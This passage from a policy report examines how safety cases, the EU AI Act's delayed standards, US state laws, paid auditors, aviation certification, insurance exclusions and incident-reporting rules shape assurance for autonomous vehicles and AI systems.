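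Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, recovered less well. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company then halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, it cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which decided for themselves when to restart after their incidents, Cruise needed permission from a regulator that no longer trusted its account.

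Companies without a comparable crash also adopted safety cases. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products published in 2020, is built around them. The driverless-truck company Aurora published its framework in 2021, after buying Uber's self-driving division, and Waymo described its approach in 2023. Besides Uber's example, they had a practical reason to do so, since test driving alone could not show that their vehicles were safe enough. American drivers are involved in about one death per 80 million miles, so by the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. It could not drive that far before launch, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software substantially.

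The published frameworks mostly show the structure of the argument, and companies keep much of the evidence private. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case for running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks of starting the service, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although it maintained that its safety case showed this was unnecessary.

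## How are laws, standards and audits affecting uptake for AI systems?

Aurora itself decided that its safety case was complete. Lawmakers who want more than a company's own judgement can require disclosure, such as a published safety policy; a process, such as regular risk assessments; an outside audit; or evidence that a system meets a stated level of safety. Only such evidence amounts to a safety guarantee, but AI laws in Europe and US states mostly require disclosure and processes.

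### How the EU AI Act is meant to work

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would go through four steps:

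1. The Act sets a general requirement. The software must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and the company must manage its risks.
2. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a technical standard that explains how to meet the requirement.
3. The European Commission checks the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.
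4. The company assesses its software, declares that it conforms, and puts it on sale.

This presumption of conformity is valuable because it moves the burden of proof to the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company may ignore the standard and produce its own evidence, but then it has to persuade the authorities that the evidence is good enough. Before 2011, aircraft makers that wanted to replace tests with proofs were similarly unsure whether the authorities would accept them.

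Companies often do the assessment themselves. The recruitment company checks its own software. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. For products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the existing product law, which sometimes lets it rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who concluded that companies largely certify themselves.

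The standards bodies published their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", but a company could follow these procedures and still sell software that ranks applicants badly. Levy and Perl found that no major AI framework, in Europe or elsewhere, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

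### Why the high-risk duties moved

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the first original deadline. It mainly cites delays in preparing the standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the law depends on.

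Some standards were very late. The draft on cybersecurity was due out for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. A draft on logging what an AI system does was more than 15 months late at the same stage. In October 2025 the standards bodies had agreed to skip the final vote on drafts that did well in the comment period. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional measure and explains that comments on those drafts will wait for the next version. Skipping the vote saves time, but faults identified in the comments will remain in the first edition.

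After a standard is published, the Commission still has to cite it. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. If citation again takes three months, companies will have about three months before the duties apply.

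Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't reasonably comply until they know what compliance involves. Suppose the work costs €300,000, and a company that starts without a standard has a 50% chance of having to repeat it when the standard appears. Its expected cost is €450,000, so waiting saves it €150,000 on average. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly says that standards help companies turn legal requirements into concrete processes. But companies could always have complied without standards, which the Act does not make compulsory. They can start keeping logs or recording complaints without one.

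The delay also benefited companies that had done nothing to prepare. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline paid for the work 16 months before their competitors had to, and they may also wait when the next deadline approaches.

The rules for existing systems strengthen this incentive. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without extra certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Recruitment software launched on 1 December 2027 could therefore escape duties that would apply to the same software launched a day later. The company would also have a reason to put off any safety improvement large enough to count as a significant change. The exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities, which must eventually comply even if they stay the same.

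The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates the EU eventually adopted. This would have guaranteed companies some time with the finished standards. But the committee writing the standards includes experts from industry, whose employers would have gained time from slow drafting. The fixed dates remove that incentive. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Some managers may still expect one because the last arrived six days before the deadline, which makes the new dates less convincing than the year 2000 deadline, which nobody could move.

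The delay is easiest to defend for accuracy and cybersecurity, where companies had no agreed way to show they had done enough. Record-keeping depended more on staff time than on a standard, so the delay is harder to defend there.

### Enforcement on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, took effect in August 2025 as planned. Developers must document new models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

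Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Much of the code concerns how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, which requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. Someone with that responsibility might have acted on the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion. But a company whose model is unsafe can still meet the commitment in full, and following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

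The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information the same month, though reports differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he probably saw the requests himself.

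According to Mondaq, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It sent separate requests about safety, security and outside testing to developers whose names and number it did not publish. The safety inquiry may therefore involve far fewer companies than some press reports suggested.

On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let it check developers' claims, which it cannot do by requesting documents. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار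 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

Incidents and earlier arguments both shaped this first round of enforcement. Lawmakers had set the start date for the Commission's new powers two years earlier, so the July breaches were not the reason it received them. The breaches probably did make safety more urgent once the Commission had those powers, but they can't explain the copyright requests, which it would have had reason to send anyway.

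### Laws and promises in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have acted on their own. The table covers four state measures and one voluntary national agreement. The entries for the two California bills describe their 2025 drafts.

| Measure | What it involves | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers publish how they manage severe risks, and report safety incidents | Disclosure |
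| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Audit |
| California SB 813 | Developers can choose to have a state-approved private body certify their models | Voluntary audit |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence | Process, for auditors only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary process and audit |

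None of these measures sets a level of safety that a model must reach. SB 813 could come closest if the state gave the private certifiers a measurable target.

Disclosure helps outsiders notice when a company breaks a promise, but it does not ensure that the promise is a good one. New York's penalties are also small for a frontier developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million under the European rules.

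The value of an annual audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks a company against its own safety framework, vague promises are easier to meet than precise ones. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but a company that promises only to take "appropriate measures" can pass almost any audit. Compulsory audits could therefore lead companies to make their frameworks less specific, unless the law also sets minimum content for them.

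President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which has no legal force, on 29 September 2026. Disclosure under the voluntary commitments of 2023 had ranged widely but included very little about protecting model weights. An outside auditor could improve on that record, but a company that finds the auditor inconvenient can leave the accord without breaking any law.

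### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for auditing. The paper argues that publishing more information can't by itself justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the important details are confidential and only experts can interpret them. Accountants deal with the same problem by examining a company's private records and publishing a conclusion. The paper proposes giving AI auditors similar access to models, training records and staff. It also proposes that they examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before its release.

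Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access and covers more of the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. A law that required audits today would therefore produce evidence that depends partly on the developer's honesty.

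An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. This would make audits more like safety guarantees, which also depend on stated assumptions. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though this does not make the technical limits they describe less credible.

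Another proposal would turn auditors into private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar one. The government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify them. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that earned a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. The verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and the government could withdraw the licence of any whose customers failed to meet the standard. California's SB 813 follows much the same plan.

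In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that the verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency. The agencies had government approval, but strict ratings lost them business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

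A verifier can have a financial incentive to be lenient with a developer that pays it. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer. If it is strict, there is a 50% chance that the developer leaves, for an average loss of $2.5 million. If it is lenient, there is a 2% chance of a serious failure that leads to the verifier losing its licence, worth $50 million, for an average loss of $1 million.

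Either of two changes would reverse the result. If the state assigned verifiers at random, developers could not leave strict ones, so a verifier would lose no money by being strict. Scholl replies that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. The other change would be to make the verifier pay the first $100 million of any damage. Leniency would then cost it an average of $3 million a year, more than strictness would. The Hartford boiler insurer similarly paid for the explosions that its inspectors failed to prevent.

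Scholl also expects little help from customers. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because the buyer could die in a fire there. Many buyers of AI systems would suffer only a small part of the harm from a serious failure, so they may prefer a product whose verifier allows more new features.

His objection is strong against any scheme in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, but it doesn't apply to outside checking in general. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, a non-profit body to audit the auditors under government-approved standards, and other ways of paying for audits. Most of what companies and legislators have adopted lacks these measures, although AB 1405 addresses some conflicts of interest. The developer still usually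 pays, as with Anthropic's payments to Accenture.

Even an honest auditor may lack a good test. A commenter on Scholl's article noted that the rating agencies could read all the loan records, while nobody can yet read everything that happens inside a large model. If auditors publish their tests, developers can train models to pass them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which evaluators kept some test content secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation depends on many assumptions about how companies behave, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for measuring them.

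### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation already requires demonstrated results, such as fewer than one failure per billion hours for flight controls, which is one reason it has been slow to allow AI. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but it excludes crashes in which software correctly followed dangerous requirements, as the flight-control software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

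The usual certification evidence does not suit learned software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones and trace every piece of code back to them. They can't do this for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, because nobody can break "find the runway" into requirements for millions of individual weights. Engineers use a neural network for this task because they can't write down what a runway looks like in every kind of weather.

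Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either. In ordinary software, an untested line may contain a fault that appears only in rare conditions. But a neural network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single image can run almost all of the code. The engineers could report nearly complete coverage after one test without knowing how the network handles fog.

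Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the training data. Assessors need to know whether the images include snow, low sun and worn markings, and whether the network has learned to recognise the runway or something that usually appears near it. Tests alone cannot support a failure rate of one in a billion. The easiest uses to approve are therefore those in which a pilot or conventional software can catch the network's mistakes, because the network then has a much less demanding target to meet.

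The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, since 2019. The first version focuses on systems that finish learning before they enter service, because a network that kept changing in flight would no longer be the one authorities had approved. The standard was still a draft in 2025, after six years, which is as long as the whole revision of DO-178B took.

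The EU AI Act leaves aircraft approval to aviation law, but it requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing new aviation rules.

Whether this counts as late adoption depends on the network. Verifiers can already handle networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, so for systems of that size, the lack of a standard may soon be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a technique. Engineers still have no way to produce the evidence for a camera system, and finishing the standard would not change that.

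### Insurance without a record of claims

Insurers could reward safer AI with lower premiums, as some did for anaesthetists who used better monitors, but many have started by limiting what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some policies that protect directors and professional firms.

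Besides lacking data, insurers face the risk that many AI systems will fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The expected total is $100 million. If the failures are independent, the actual total will almost always be between about $80 million and $120 million, which the insurer can plan for. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the expected total is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Few insurers could survive that loss, even if they had estimated the average accurately.

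Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard it wrote. This resembles the Hartford arrangement if the company also bears most of the losses, but much less so if another insurer does.

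Excluding AI risks from an insurance policy can encourage prevention, because the company then has to pay for its own failures, but it has little effect on a start-up with too few assets to pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide quickly which exclusions to allow, and require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Where the government is a large customer, this requirement could give developers a reason to buy insurance even if no law demands it.

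### No common way to count incidents

Insurers and regulators would both learn faster if companies reported incidents in the same way. The existing rules differ even on how soon a company must report:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

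The rules also differ on what counts as an incident. California's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, while the European code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, fits the European category more clearly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, but governments and companies don't have to use it.

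Even with a shared definition of an incident, incident counts would not account for how much each system was used. Suppose one developer reports ten incidents in a million hours of agent activity, and another reports four in 100,000 hours. The second developer has fewer incidents, but its rate is four times as high. Researchers could compare airlines because they knew the number of both departures and accidents, but frontier developers do not have to publish a figure equivalent to departures. The first developer might also have better monitoring and detect incidents that the second would miss. An insurer that based premiums on the number of reports would then charge more to the developer with better monitoring.
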